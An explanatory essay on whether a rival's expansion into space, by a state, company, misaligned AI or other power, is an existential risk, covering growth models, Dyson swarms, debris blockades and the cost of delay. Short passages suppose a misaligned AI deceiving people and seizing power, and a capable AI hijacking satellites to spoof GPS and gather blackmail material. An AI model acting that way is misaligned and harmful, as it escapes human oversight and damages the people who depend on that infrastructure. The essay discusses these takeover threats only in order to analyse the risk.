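# Existential risk from a rival's expansion into space, and whether delaying that expansion is defensible

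## How a rival's expansion could be an existential risk

A civilisation that can build machines in space that build more machines has access to far more matter and energy than any country has ever held. Expansion here means growth in the matter and energy an agent controls, whether on Earth, in the solar system or among the stars. It may happen unevenly, and one agent might get so far ahead that everyone else permanently loses their say over the future. Economists and philosophers have written about this possibility since at least the late 1990s, and they disagree about how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether anyone may hold the expansion back.

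An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what the future could have been worth. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The definition usually quoted, from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), covers any threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that its prospects of developing well will suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", including one where civilisation survives intact but in a terrible form with little or no value.

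A mining company could land self-copying machinery on the asteroids and sell metal to Earth for years while the machinery multiplies. Some decades later, the company could be collecting most of the Sun's light and sending out ships that carry its charter to other stars. Nobody outside the company could then change what happens to almost everything within reach. If the company used it poorly, most of what the future could have been worth would be lost, even though nobody had died, people on Earth might be richer than before, and there was more activity in space than ever.

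In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that a nation or company that took resources in space first could come to dominate all others without attacking them or making them poorer in absolute terms. They compare this to Russia, whose territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and which still draws power from that land after several changes of regime.

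Bostrom calls such a case flawed realisation. Humanity, or whatever succeeds it, comes close to the highest feasible level of technology, but in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can later correct. Both conditions are required. If a company shut everyone out and then built a magnificent civilisation open to everyone, its victims could fairly resent what it did, but it would not have caused an existential catastrophe on this account unless self-government is itself a large part of what makes a future good. Whether a rival's victory is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on a judgement about value. Bostrom accepts that physical facts can settle whether humanity is extinct, but not whether a rich and busy future is flawed.

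Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether existential catastrophe should be defined as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The choice affects whether a rival's expansion counts as one. Suppose a dictator controls the whole solar system and there is a one in ten chance that the dictator will one day share it. Most of the expected value is gone, though the potential arguably remains. Anyone deciding whether to resist the dictator has reason to care about the expected value.

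### Who the rival might be

A rival is any agent or group whose aims differ from those of others and whose expansion would exclude them. The literature discusses five kinds: a state or bloc of states, a company, a misaligned artificial agent (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), a post-human lineage, and an alien civilisation.

States and companies are the nearest rivals and the easiest to bargain with. They already make treaties and contracts, they want many of the same things as their competitors, and people run them. They could still be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that an authoritarian state may be able to grow its industry faster than a democracy by saving more and ignoring environmental rules. They also think a company at the technological frontier might build an automated army from scratch. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought,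 a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects human-directed futures to differ enormously in worth, while allowing that any two of them may be far more alike than either is like a future under machines.

A misaligned artificial agent could appear just as soon, and we would have less assurance that it shares any of our values. Bargaining with it might work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that giving AI systems some freedom to pursue their goals openly could weaken their incentive to deceive people and seize power, although the same freedom might make a takeover easier. Humans would have to make the offer while they still have something the agent wants and cannot take.

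Post-human lineages are our own descendants, altered by technology or evolution until they are no longer recognisably the same species. They begin with our values and may drift from them. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*, so he does not treat the change of species as a loss. Such a transformation might be very desirable, and permanently ruling it out might itself be an existential catastrophe. A post-human lineage is therefore a rival only if it shuts others out and wants something different. Bargaining with it would at first be like bargaining with relatives, but might be closer to diplomacy with strangers after a long separation between distant stars.

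Aliens are the most remote case. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson expects that even a power that dominated Earth would meet competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. That figure depends on guesses about quantities nobody has observed. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a deliberately simple model by the astronomer David Kipping with three such unknowns: how often a galaxy starts producing self-copying probes, how fast the probes travel, and when in cosmic history the first ones appear. We can't bargain with aliens before contact, when they may already be the stronger party, and we can't say much about their values. Aliens also affect the stakes. Forethought's essay puts the chance that they would eventually settle our part of the cosmos, if all life on Earth died out, at around 50%. To the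 extent that this is right, human extinction would have more effect on who lives here than on whether anyone does.

### Three scales of expansion

Earth's economy is the smallest scale on which a rival could expand, and it still has a lot of room to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people use energy at about 0.01% of the rate at which sunlight reaches Earth, so energy use could grow a hundredfold using the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans. A country or company could therefore gain a commanding lead before leaving the planet.

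The next scale is the Sun, which gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some twenty trillion times human energy use. Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion of this. The usual proposal for collecting it is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. The older name is "Dyson sphere", but the collectors don't form a rigid shell. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe thin mirrors made with metal from Mercury, each on its own orbit, that concentrate sunlight on engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, is about 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Early collectors would power the mining for later ones, so Armstrong and Sandberg think the work could take decades rather than millennia. Even one thousandth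 of a full swarm would give a rival about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars besides the Sun, and a fast enough craft could still reach billions of other galaxies, though cosmic expansion is steadily carrying some of them out of reach. Sending a fleet of settlers across such distances would be extremely hard. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, would avoid this difficulty by building copies of itself from material at its destination. It needs no living passengers, only the instructions and tools for starting an industry. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which is in effect a small solar-powered machine for building a large factory that makes more acorns. They assume that the self-copying part weighs 30 grams, and they take an upper limit of 500 tonnes from a cautious 1980 design. Nobody has built either. Copying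 makes the number of stars manageable, because 38 doublings would turn one probe into more probes than the galaxy has stars.

Success at one scale provides the resources for expansion at the next. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the owner of a complete Dyson swarm could launch small probes towards every reachable galaxy using about six hours of the Sun's energy output. An agent that had lost the contest for the Sun would have few resources left to compete for other stars.

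### Winning, ruling and lasting

A decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom made standard, is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, an economy that dominates Earth could lose its advantage to a weaker power that harnessed the Sun's energy in space first.

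Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own position and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A government of Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it to form a singleton, and a singleton might also form by consent.

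Lock-in is when some feature of civilisation, such as who rules or by what values, becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), there is real uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run before the moment of lock-in, and far fewer outcomes have any serious chance afterwards. A feature can be locked in even if its rulers are able to change course, as long as they almost certainly won't. The paper's examples include human extinction and a case with no ruler, in which many independent groups send settlers in different directions and nobody can ever again coordinate the whole. A race to settle space could therefore lock something in even if nobody won it.

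### Being shut out, and being worn down

People who worry about a race into space often conflate two fears. One is exclusion, in which the rival takes what others would have used. The other is value erosion, the lasting loss of what people care about because competition rewards agents who sacrifice it. Unlike exclusion, value erosion doesn't require a winner with the wrong aims; it can happen even when every competitor starts with decent aims, and it can spoil the result whoever wins.

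*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes how value erosion could happen in space. Settlers travel to a star, grow a colony and send out new settlers. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, only settlers with the fastest sustainable strategy stay near the frontier, and colonies that stop to enjoy what they have fall behind. Selection therefore determines who is at the frontier, regardless of what the founders wanted.

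There is an earthly precedent of sorts. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land, although early farmers were worse fed and more diseased. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, and no one had chosen it. Assadi calls a future that arrives this way "evolutionary" and names three things that could prevent one: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so great that groups can safely ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, then, setting aside extinction and AI takeover,

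P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts each of these at one half must put the chance of an evolutionary future at one in eight or more. Assadi offers no figures and does not claim that the result would be bad. Competition also produced much of what is good in the world today. Assadi argues only that fitness and goodness are different properties, so a future determined by fitness could fall drastically short of the best one available.

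The size of the danger depends on how much of a disadvantage decency is in a race. Carl Shulman, in a 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium, compares a civilisation that fills star systems with happy lives with "Locusts" that care only about spreading, and asks how large the Locusts' advantage would be. It might be small. Assadi, citing Shulman, notes that a group with other aims could match its competitors during the race and turn to those aims once it was safe. This is a strong reply to Hanson's picture if the race ends and the group's values survive it, but neither is certain.

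Exclusion and value erosion also need different remedies. A single victor would end the competition, and with it the erosion, but would exclude everybody else. Sharing space among many powers prevents exclusion but may leave them competing. Bostrom's case for a singleton is largely that it could stop a wasteful race. The case against is that if the singleton turns bad, so does the whole civilisation.

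### Three kinds of delay

"Delay" is just as ambiguous. It can mean self-restraint (holding back one's own expansion), agreed delay (holding back together under an agreement), or imposed delay (holding somebody else back against their will). Parties can also delay decisions about space without delaying expansion itself. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance to keep options open, and a government could postpone deciding who owns the stars while companies went on mining asteroids.

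Bostrom argues that a civilisation loses little by waiting. Even at the speed of light, it would need billions of years to reach 1% of the resources it could ever have, so what matters is using them well later on, and a delay of several million years is "brief". This is a good argument for agreed delay, provided the agreement holds. It supports self-restraint only if no rival is expanding, since otherwise the party that waits loses whatever the rival takes in the meantime. It also shows that a party whose expansion is delayed by others may lose little from the wait itself, but not that anyone has the right to impose the delay by force, or that doing so would be safe.

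Fear of a rival is a reason to seek an agreement or to obstruct the rival, and a reason against holding back alone. An agreement can also impose delay on those who never signed it, if its members mean to enforce it against everyone.

### Five positions and three questions

The main answers to the threat of a rival's expansion are these:

- Expand first, so that the rival cannot take everything.
- Wait, perhaps for a long reflection (a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps such as settling the stars), because haste risks more than patience costs.
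- Leave the stars unsettled for as long as possible, since distant colonies would come to fear and attack one another, a view Phil Torres has defended and *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* rejects as largely flawed.
- Stop the rival by force or denial, whether the threat is imminent or may only arise later.
- Agree in advance on limits to expansion or on shares of what it brings.

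Much of the disagreement about this risk comes down to three questions. The first is how a race would go: whether a small head start would grow into control of nearly everything, and how much the contest would destroy. The second is whether early gains would last, or whether a latecomer could take a settled star system from its owners. The third is how much worse the rival's future would be than the one it replaced.

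## Expanding first so that a rival cannot

One response to a rival who might take everything is to expand into space first. People who favor this need to believe that a modest lead can grow into control of nearly everything, and that if someone is going to have that lead, it should be their own side. They can believe this without thinking their side is especially wise.

### How a lead could grow by itself

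In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country ahead in AI could end up producing almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. It couldn't under ordinary growth, because countries that grow at the same steady percentage rate stay the same size relative to each other. Recently, countries have doubled their output about every thirty years.

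The supply of labour is a major limit on growth, because factories can make more machines but not more workers to run them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, would remove that limit once it could also operate robots. A country could then spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson expects this feedback loop, along with existing ones, to make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

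A simple equation for such growth is

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the economy's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, with k = 0.001 a year for each unit of output. The leader initially grows at 6% a year and the follower at 4%.

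| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Shortly afterwards, at about 16.7 years, the equation gives the leader infinite output. No real economy could produce that much, so the equation can only describe growth until it nears some physical limit.

The follower in this example reaches 60 after eight years and four months and then repeats the leader's path. The gap in years stays the same, but the leader fits more growth into it as growth speeds up. In a similar example from Davidson, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth rate. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

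Most economists don't expect anything like this and, according to *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, foresee growth of a few percentage points at best, comparable to what earlier general-purpose technologies brought. Part of the disagreement is over whether machines will ever replace nearly all labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economists' own growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if people still did the research.

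*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most concrete estimate, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work, with 2017 production methods and no new inventions, the economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. The first doubling would take several years because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. Today's economy can't double every year because new factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. *The industrial explosion* also estimates that robot factories could copy themselves in about a year with current physical technology. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates four to eight months if production methods adapt to a workforce of machines.

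These estimates support only half of Davidson's argument. With fixed technology, an automated economy grows exponentially, and two countries that automated on the same day would keep their relative sizes. A head start would give the leader a large but constant advantage. As Binder notes, two years at yearly doublings means four times the production; at four-month doublings, it would mean 64 times. For the advantage to keep growing, technology has to keep shortening the doubling time. That is plausible if machines also do the research, but input-output tables can't show how much shorter the doubling time would get.

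### What could hold the leader back

Davidson's equation leaves out trade between countries, although countries that trade grow together as a bloc. If the United States kept its present 25% of world output, it couldn't outgrow everyone else, because the other 75% could trade among themselves and grow faster. It would also have a poor bargaining position, since its share would shrink towards nothing if it refused to trade. Davidson concludes that the argument holds only for a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output.

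A single country might come to account for more than half of the world economy. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise during the transition to AGI would take the United States to about 70%, or China to about two thirds. One country's rise over four centuries is weak evidence for another's over a few decades, though it shows that shares can change a lot. An alliance could pass half sooner. Davidson puts the United States and its allies above half already, but the shares listed for them add up to just 50.5%, so losing even Australia would put the bloc below half.

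The threshold also suggests a more modest way to follow the advice. On this model, a country that only wants to avoid being left behind would be safe without outgrowing anyone if it belonged to a bloc that held at least half of world output and whose members kept trading with each other.

Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Chip production, for example, depends on specialised steps done in many places, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover how to do them. Davidson isn't convinced. If a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader that had more than half of the total would still have more than half, and an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon make up the loss. The leader could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate a deal that let it keep trading and still pull ahead.

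This answer depends on when the leader breaks off trade. In the worked example, cutting both economies to a third at the start would reduce the leader's growth rate from 6% to 2% and, unless it recovered the lost output some other way, delay its take-off from year 17 to year 50. Breaking off trade would do the leader little harm only once its growth was already very fast, and by then it would have spent years selling its technology to the countries it meant to leave behind.

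Davidson finds the objection from copying fairly convincing. Countries behind the frontier can imitate what the leader had to invent, which is partly how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States in the last century. AI is also hard to keep secret. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model did more computing on each answer, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of any model it can buy access to, and take apart any robot it can buy.

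The leader's own companies would have good reason to spread the technology further. Suppose American firms had the best AI. Most of the world's factories and workers would still be elsewhere, so the firms could make a great deal of money by having their AI systems direct workers in, for example, German factories. The new robots would then be in Germany and would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer, and the firms might lose the business to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop such sales, and is unsure whether anyone would make it. A small group might, if it seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. A likelier candidate is an alliance that extended today's export controls on AI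 chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a Chinese-led bloc that used similar controls to outgrow its own rivals.

Copying might also be too slow to matter. If research in the leading country ran at a hundred times its normal speed while engineers elsewhere still worked at a human pace, a product would be obsolete before those engineers worked out how to make it. This would be a serious problem for a country without advanced AI, but less so for one whose AI was nearly as good, because that AI could speed up copying too, and copying starts with more clues than inventing does. So the outcome depends on how far behind the second-best AI is, and whether it catches up before the leader has built most of the new factories.

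Forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else also sets a precedent that some members could later use against the others. Imagine a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson calls the objection interesting but doesn't think it would necessarily stop anyone, since members might take the risk or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. Davidson finds two other answers more compelling. A shared ideology could unite the members against outsiders without giving them a reason to turn on each other, and if the bloc were a single country, its government could prevent a split. The second answer is stronger, but it works only for a country that can outgrow the rest of the world without allies.

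Even then, a country with 99% of world output might not have a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson deliberately leaves military questions aside, and nuclear weapons have weakened the connection between wealth and power. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either. A big enough lead in technology might eventually let the leader disable its rivals' weapons, or move so much of its industry off the Earth that a nuclear attack could no longer cripple it. Until then, the leader might be unable to conquer even countries with insignificant economies.

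A company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, though easier to keep its secrets. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and machines, compared with about $400 trillion worth in the rest of the world. If its monopoly lasted nine months, the company would have to double its factories and machines every month to overtake everyone else, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson first thought this unlikely, expecting doublings to take about a year, but later found it more plausible because the company might have far better AI by the time the nine months began. If each doubling took four to eight months, as *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates, the company would need three to six years. A government would also have to allow a private firm to acquire the industrial base of a superpower.

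### Making a temporary lead permanent

Growth on Earth has limits. If a leader reached the highest possible level of technology, its growth would slow and others could catch up, which would eliminate even a large lead that depended on better technology.

Davidson's second argument is that a leader could avoid this by taking resources that nobody owns yet, above all the Sun's energy. Suppose every country takes a share of the solar system in proportion to its wealth. A country with 90% of world output would then get 90% of the solar system. It would be no more dominant than before, but its lead would no longer depend on better technology. Even after the other countries caught up technologically, they would together have only a tenth of the solar system's energy. By the same rule, a leader with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system, and that lead might also last.

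This is the best part of the case for expanding first, because it requires much less than the first argument does. The leader only has to be ahead when the division takes place. Growth doesn't have to be superexponential, and the leader doesn't have to permanently stop others from copying its inventions. But the argument assumes that owners can keep what they take, which is a separate question.

A country's share of the solar system might also not match its share of the world's wealth. A country with 60% of world output might take 99% of the solar system, a possibility Davidson leaves open. The other countries would foresee this and have strong reason to resist, though the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty.

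One way to take everything would be to reach space first and then fill the orbits around Earth with debris, so that nobody could follow. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates how hard that would be. The chance that debris destroys a rocket on its way out is

P = 1 − e^(−nσvT)

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket exposes to them, v is their speed relative to it, and T is the time it spends among them. A rocket leaving Earth passes through the crowded region in about eight minutes. At present levels of debris, with an exposed area of 100 square metres, this works out at one loss in about two million launches. If collisions between satellites set off a chain reaction that made the region half a million times as dangerous, about 78% of launches would still get through.

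Deliberate blocking is more worrying, because an attacker could choose the most harmful size of fragment. Forethought expects that about a million tonnes of debris, in the worst distribution of sizes and altitudes, would make ordinary launches unfeasible without better protection. Nearly 15,000 tonnes of human-made objects are in orbit today. The attacker would have to keep replacing debris as it fell back to Earth, and to exploit the blockade it would need a self-sufficient base in space beforehand. Shielding would make launches harder to block, and even thousands of tonnes of debris would be difficult to launch quickly or in secret. One party might still take everything in space, but probably not by blocking launches with debris.

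### The race for the Sun

A Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, is the obvious thing for rivals to compete over in the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated how long it might take to build one from Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They assumed that the collectors would turn a third of the sunlight reaching them into usable energy, that a tenth of this energy would go into throwing material off the planet, and that half the material would be suitable for new collectors. They also assumed that making the collectors and moving them into orbit would take five years.

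Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre. On these assumptions, the first square kilometre of collector supplies 0.3 gigawatts for lifting material. Each kilogram takes about nine megajoules to lift, so roughly 33 kilograms leave the planet every second, or a million tonnes a year. Half of that yearly mass is enough for about 130 square kilometres of new collector. Five years later, each of those square kilometres can do the same. After about six rounds, the collectors would surround the Sun.

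In the full calculation, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. The exact assumptions matter less than the feedback, since changing them mostly changes how long each round takes. But Armstrong and Sandberg were asking what humanity could do if it cooperated and had fully automated machinery. They didn't include a competitor, who might start a second swarm or interfere with the first.

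JordanStone, who writes about space governance, thinks one actor could outgrow the rest of the world by seizing resources in space. This is the second of three stages at which somebody might take control of the long-term future. The first is the contest for Earth, which advanced AI or self-copying machines might decide, and the third is the race to other stars. JordanStone roughly guesses that 70% of the long-term future will be settled in the first stage and 30% in the second. The third would settle almost nothing, because whoever held the Sun's energy could launch faster ships than anyone else and stop rivals' ships from leaving.

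A small head start could matter a great deal in the second stage. On JordanStone's assumptions, the leader's collector area grows about 80-fold in the first four years and 150-fold in five. If the leader had spent $500 million at the start, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to draw level. Any great power could find the money, but building and launching that much hardware in time would be harder. A rival might not notice at all, because the leader could pass for an asteroid-mining company for years, with its thin collectors turned so that telescopes on Earth couldn't see them, although JordanStone gives only a 20% chance that this would work, and not for long. Two swarms might not coexist peacefully, because each owner could move its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the other's.

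These estimates are weakly supported. JordanStone wrote that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build but, when asked, said the range came mostly from an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model and agreed that readers should treat it as a personal opinion. The true time could be longer or shorter. One critic pointed out that taking Mercury apart might need only four years if space industry doubled every month. A lead of a few months would then matter as much as a lead of several years would on the slower timeline.

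Another critic objected that most of the technology doesn't exist. Small, poorly funded groups are working separately on parts of it, such as extracting materials in space and beaming power over long distances. None is close to building a factory that can copy itself among the asteroids despite radiation damage. A programme bigger than Apollo might close the gap, but nobody could run one in secret. This is a good reason to doubt that an obscure company will quietly capture the Sun in the next decade or two, but it is a weaker objection to a race that begins after AGI, when machines would do the engineering.

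Davidson made the most damaging criticism, suggesting in reply to JordanStone that growth on Earth might decide the winner before expansion into space could. Human energy use could double some thirteen times before it matched the sunlight that reaches the planet. Waste heat would probably stop growth sooner, but a superexponential economy could produce an enormous lead in fewer doublings than that. The swarm would then go to whoever had already won on Earth. JordanStone answered that moving first in space might have its own advantages, such as a chance to shut others out or to start an industrial boom there before growth on Earth slows. A weaker country might even overtake a stronger one by going to space early.

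That last possibility requires the stronger country to do nothing. A power that can build self-copying industry in space can presumably build it on Earth too, and its rivals would see how much they would lose by waiting a year. If Davidson is right, a country that wanted to be first should worry much more about AI and robot factories than about rockets, though the race for the Sun's energy would still decide how long the winner's lead lasted.

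Seizing spacecraft already in orbit would be a poor substitute for either. Suppose a highly capable AI took over several hundred of the roughly 15,800 active satellites but had no robots or human agents on the ground. It could falsify GPS signals and ground flights in some regions, cut off ships and remote areas that rely on satellite links, and collect material for blackmail. But it probably couldn't gain lasting control of the world. Satellites carry less than 5% of global communications, large banks have their own atomic clocks, and backups for nearly all the affected infrastructure could come online within hours or weeks. Losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of Covid-19. The satellites could still make an attack on the ground more effective.

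### When everyone takes the advice

Each rival can make the same argument for expanding first. Suppose two equal powers are about to automate their economies, each of which will then double every year. Either could start a year sooner by skipping safety checks on its AI. If only one does so, it will have twice the other's output. If both do, their output will be equal, but neither will have made the checks. Each power improves its position relative to the other by hurrying, whatever the other does, but if both hurry, they end up worse off than if both had waited.

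Binder thinks that holding back would be very hard to sustain. If the United States gave up robots and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both gave them up, they would have to stop every other country from building or importing them. The reward for defecting would never go away, and Binder expects that "someone would say yes." A supporter of expanding first can therefore argue that the race will happen anyway, and that a country that stays out of it will simply lose.

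This reply is stronger for a country that wants to keep up than for one that wants to win outright. A country can keep up while trading with its rivals and letting them copy its machines, which gives them less reason to panic. To outgrow them, it would have to block sales and guard its technology, at some loss to itself. Its rivals could see that they were about to become the 49 in Davidson's example, and that their chances of preventing it would get worse every year, so they would have good reason to hurry as well, or to attack while they still could. The leader might promise to respect their sovereignty once it had won, but by then they could no longer enforce that promise.

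## Waiting before expanding

The case for waiting usually starts by assuming that the universe has only one civilisation, which can settle the stars whenever it likes because nobody else will take them first. People who favour waiting ask what that civilisation would lose by staying at home for a thousand or a million years, and what it could do with the time.

### A huge loss that is also a tiny one

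*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost while the resources of space go unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could draw 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star and run a human mind on 10¹⁷ operations a second. It could then support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lived for about a century, every century of delay would lose 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that computers could have minds, Bostrom offers a lower estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

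This is a moral loss only if the lives would be worth living, which Bostrom thinks is a modest assumption about any civilisation able to settle a supercluster. Value also has to add up, so that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many other people are happy or because it comes later. Bostrom's argument needs only some significant part of what is good to add up in this way, and it still holds if we mildly prefer the present. Someone who rejects the premise entirely has little reason either to regret the delay or to want the galaxies.

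Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, even though delay loses value, and shortens the advice to "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can affect today last years or decades, and a civilisation that destroys itself before expanding loses everything. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For example, if the resources would yield value at a steady rate for a billion years, waiting 10 million years would lose 1% of the total. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use that phrase for the loss from never expanding, though Bostrom used it for the loss from expanding late.

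A delay that made nobody safer or wiser would still be a small loss, so the argument doesn't show that waiting is good in itself.

### What cosmic expansion takes away

Some galaxies will also move permanently out of reach while we wait, because the space between groups of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate. Light leaving Earth today can only ever reach places that are now within 16.5 billion light years. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls this sphere the affectable universe and calculates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see.

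The sphere's radius shrinks by about one light year each year, measured against the present positions of the galaxies. Its volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, so the yearly loss is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. A thousand years of waiting therefore costs

1,000 × 1/5,000,000,000 = 2/10,000,000

of what we could reach today, or two parts in 10 million. A million years costs about 0.02%. Losses become serious only over much longer delays.

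| Delay | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 99.99998% |
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain, the 55 galaxies (including ours) that gravity holds together.

Ord estimates that each year of waiting loses about three galaxies. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the plan to dismantle Mercury, has put the loss at slightly more than one. The estimates probably differ because the two count galaxies differently. Ord uses a 2016 estimate that implies 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe, whereas astronomers used to quote figures nearer 100 billion. With a quarter as many galaxies, Ord's three a year would become about one. Many of the extra galaxies are small and faint, so including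 them raises the number lost without adding much to the amount of matter lost. The decision whether to wait depends on the share lost each year, which is the same on either count.

The starlight wasted during a delay may matter even less than Bostrom supposed. Ord notes that stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, while dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that learned to do this would lose little from the starlight that escaped before it arrived. If the only loss from waiting were the galaxies that moved out of reach, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

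### If dark energy is changing

Ord's calculation assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. In 2025, galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) gave cosmologists some reason to doubt this. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) measured how the universe has expanded by using a standard length, the characteristic spacing between galaxies left by sound waves in the early universe.

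*Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that the DESI data, combined with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow, favour changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma. Adding observations of exploding stars gives between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require five sigma to announce a discovery. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*. Wang and Mota (2025) argue that DESI's result isn't robust, in *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?*

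The consequences depend on a number called w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has w = −1. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, cosmic expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If w rises above −1/3 and stays there, a ship could eventually reach any galaxy. We could then still reach the galaxies we seem to lose by waiting, only later. If w stays below −1, cosmic expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip".

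*Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) fits a model in which the universe's expansion stops accelerating between 27 and 92 billion years from now, which also removes the limit on how far we can reach. The range is so wide because the model extrapolates far beyond the data. A different model, from Gialamas and colleagues, favours a future change in dark energy that might end with the universe collapsing. Even firm proof that dark energy is changing today wouldn't settle which of these futures we face. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) emphasises that such proof also wouldn't show that expansion has already stopped accelerating.

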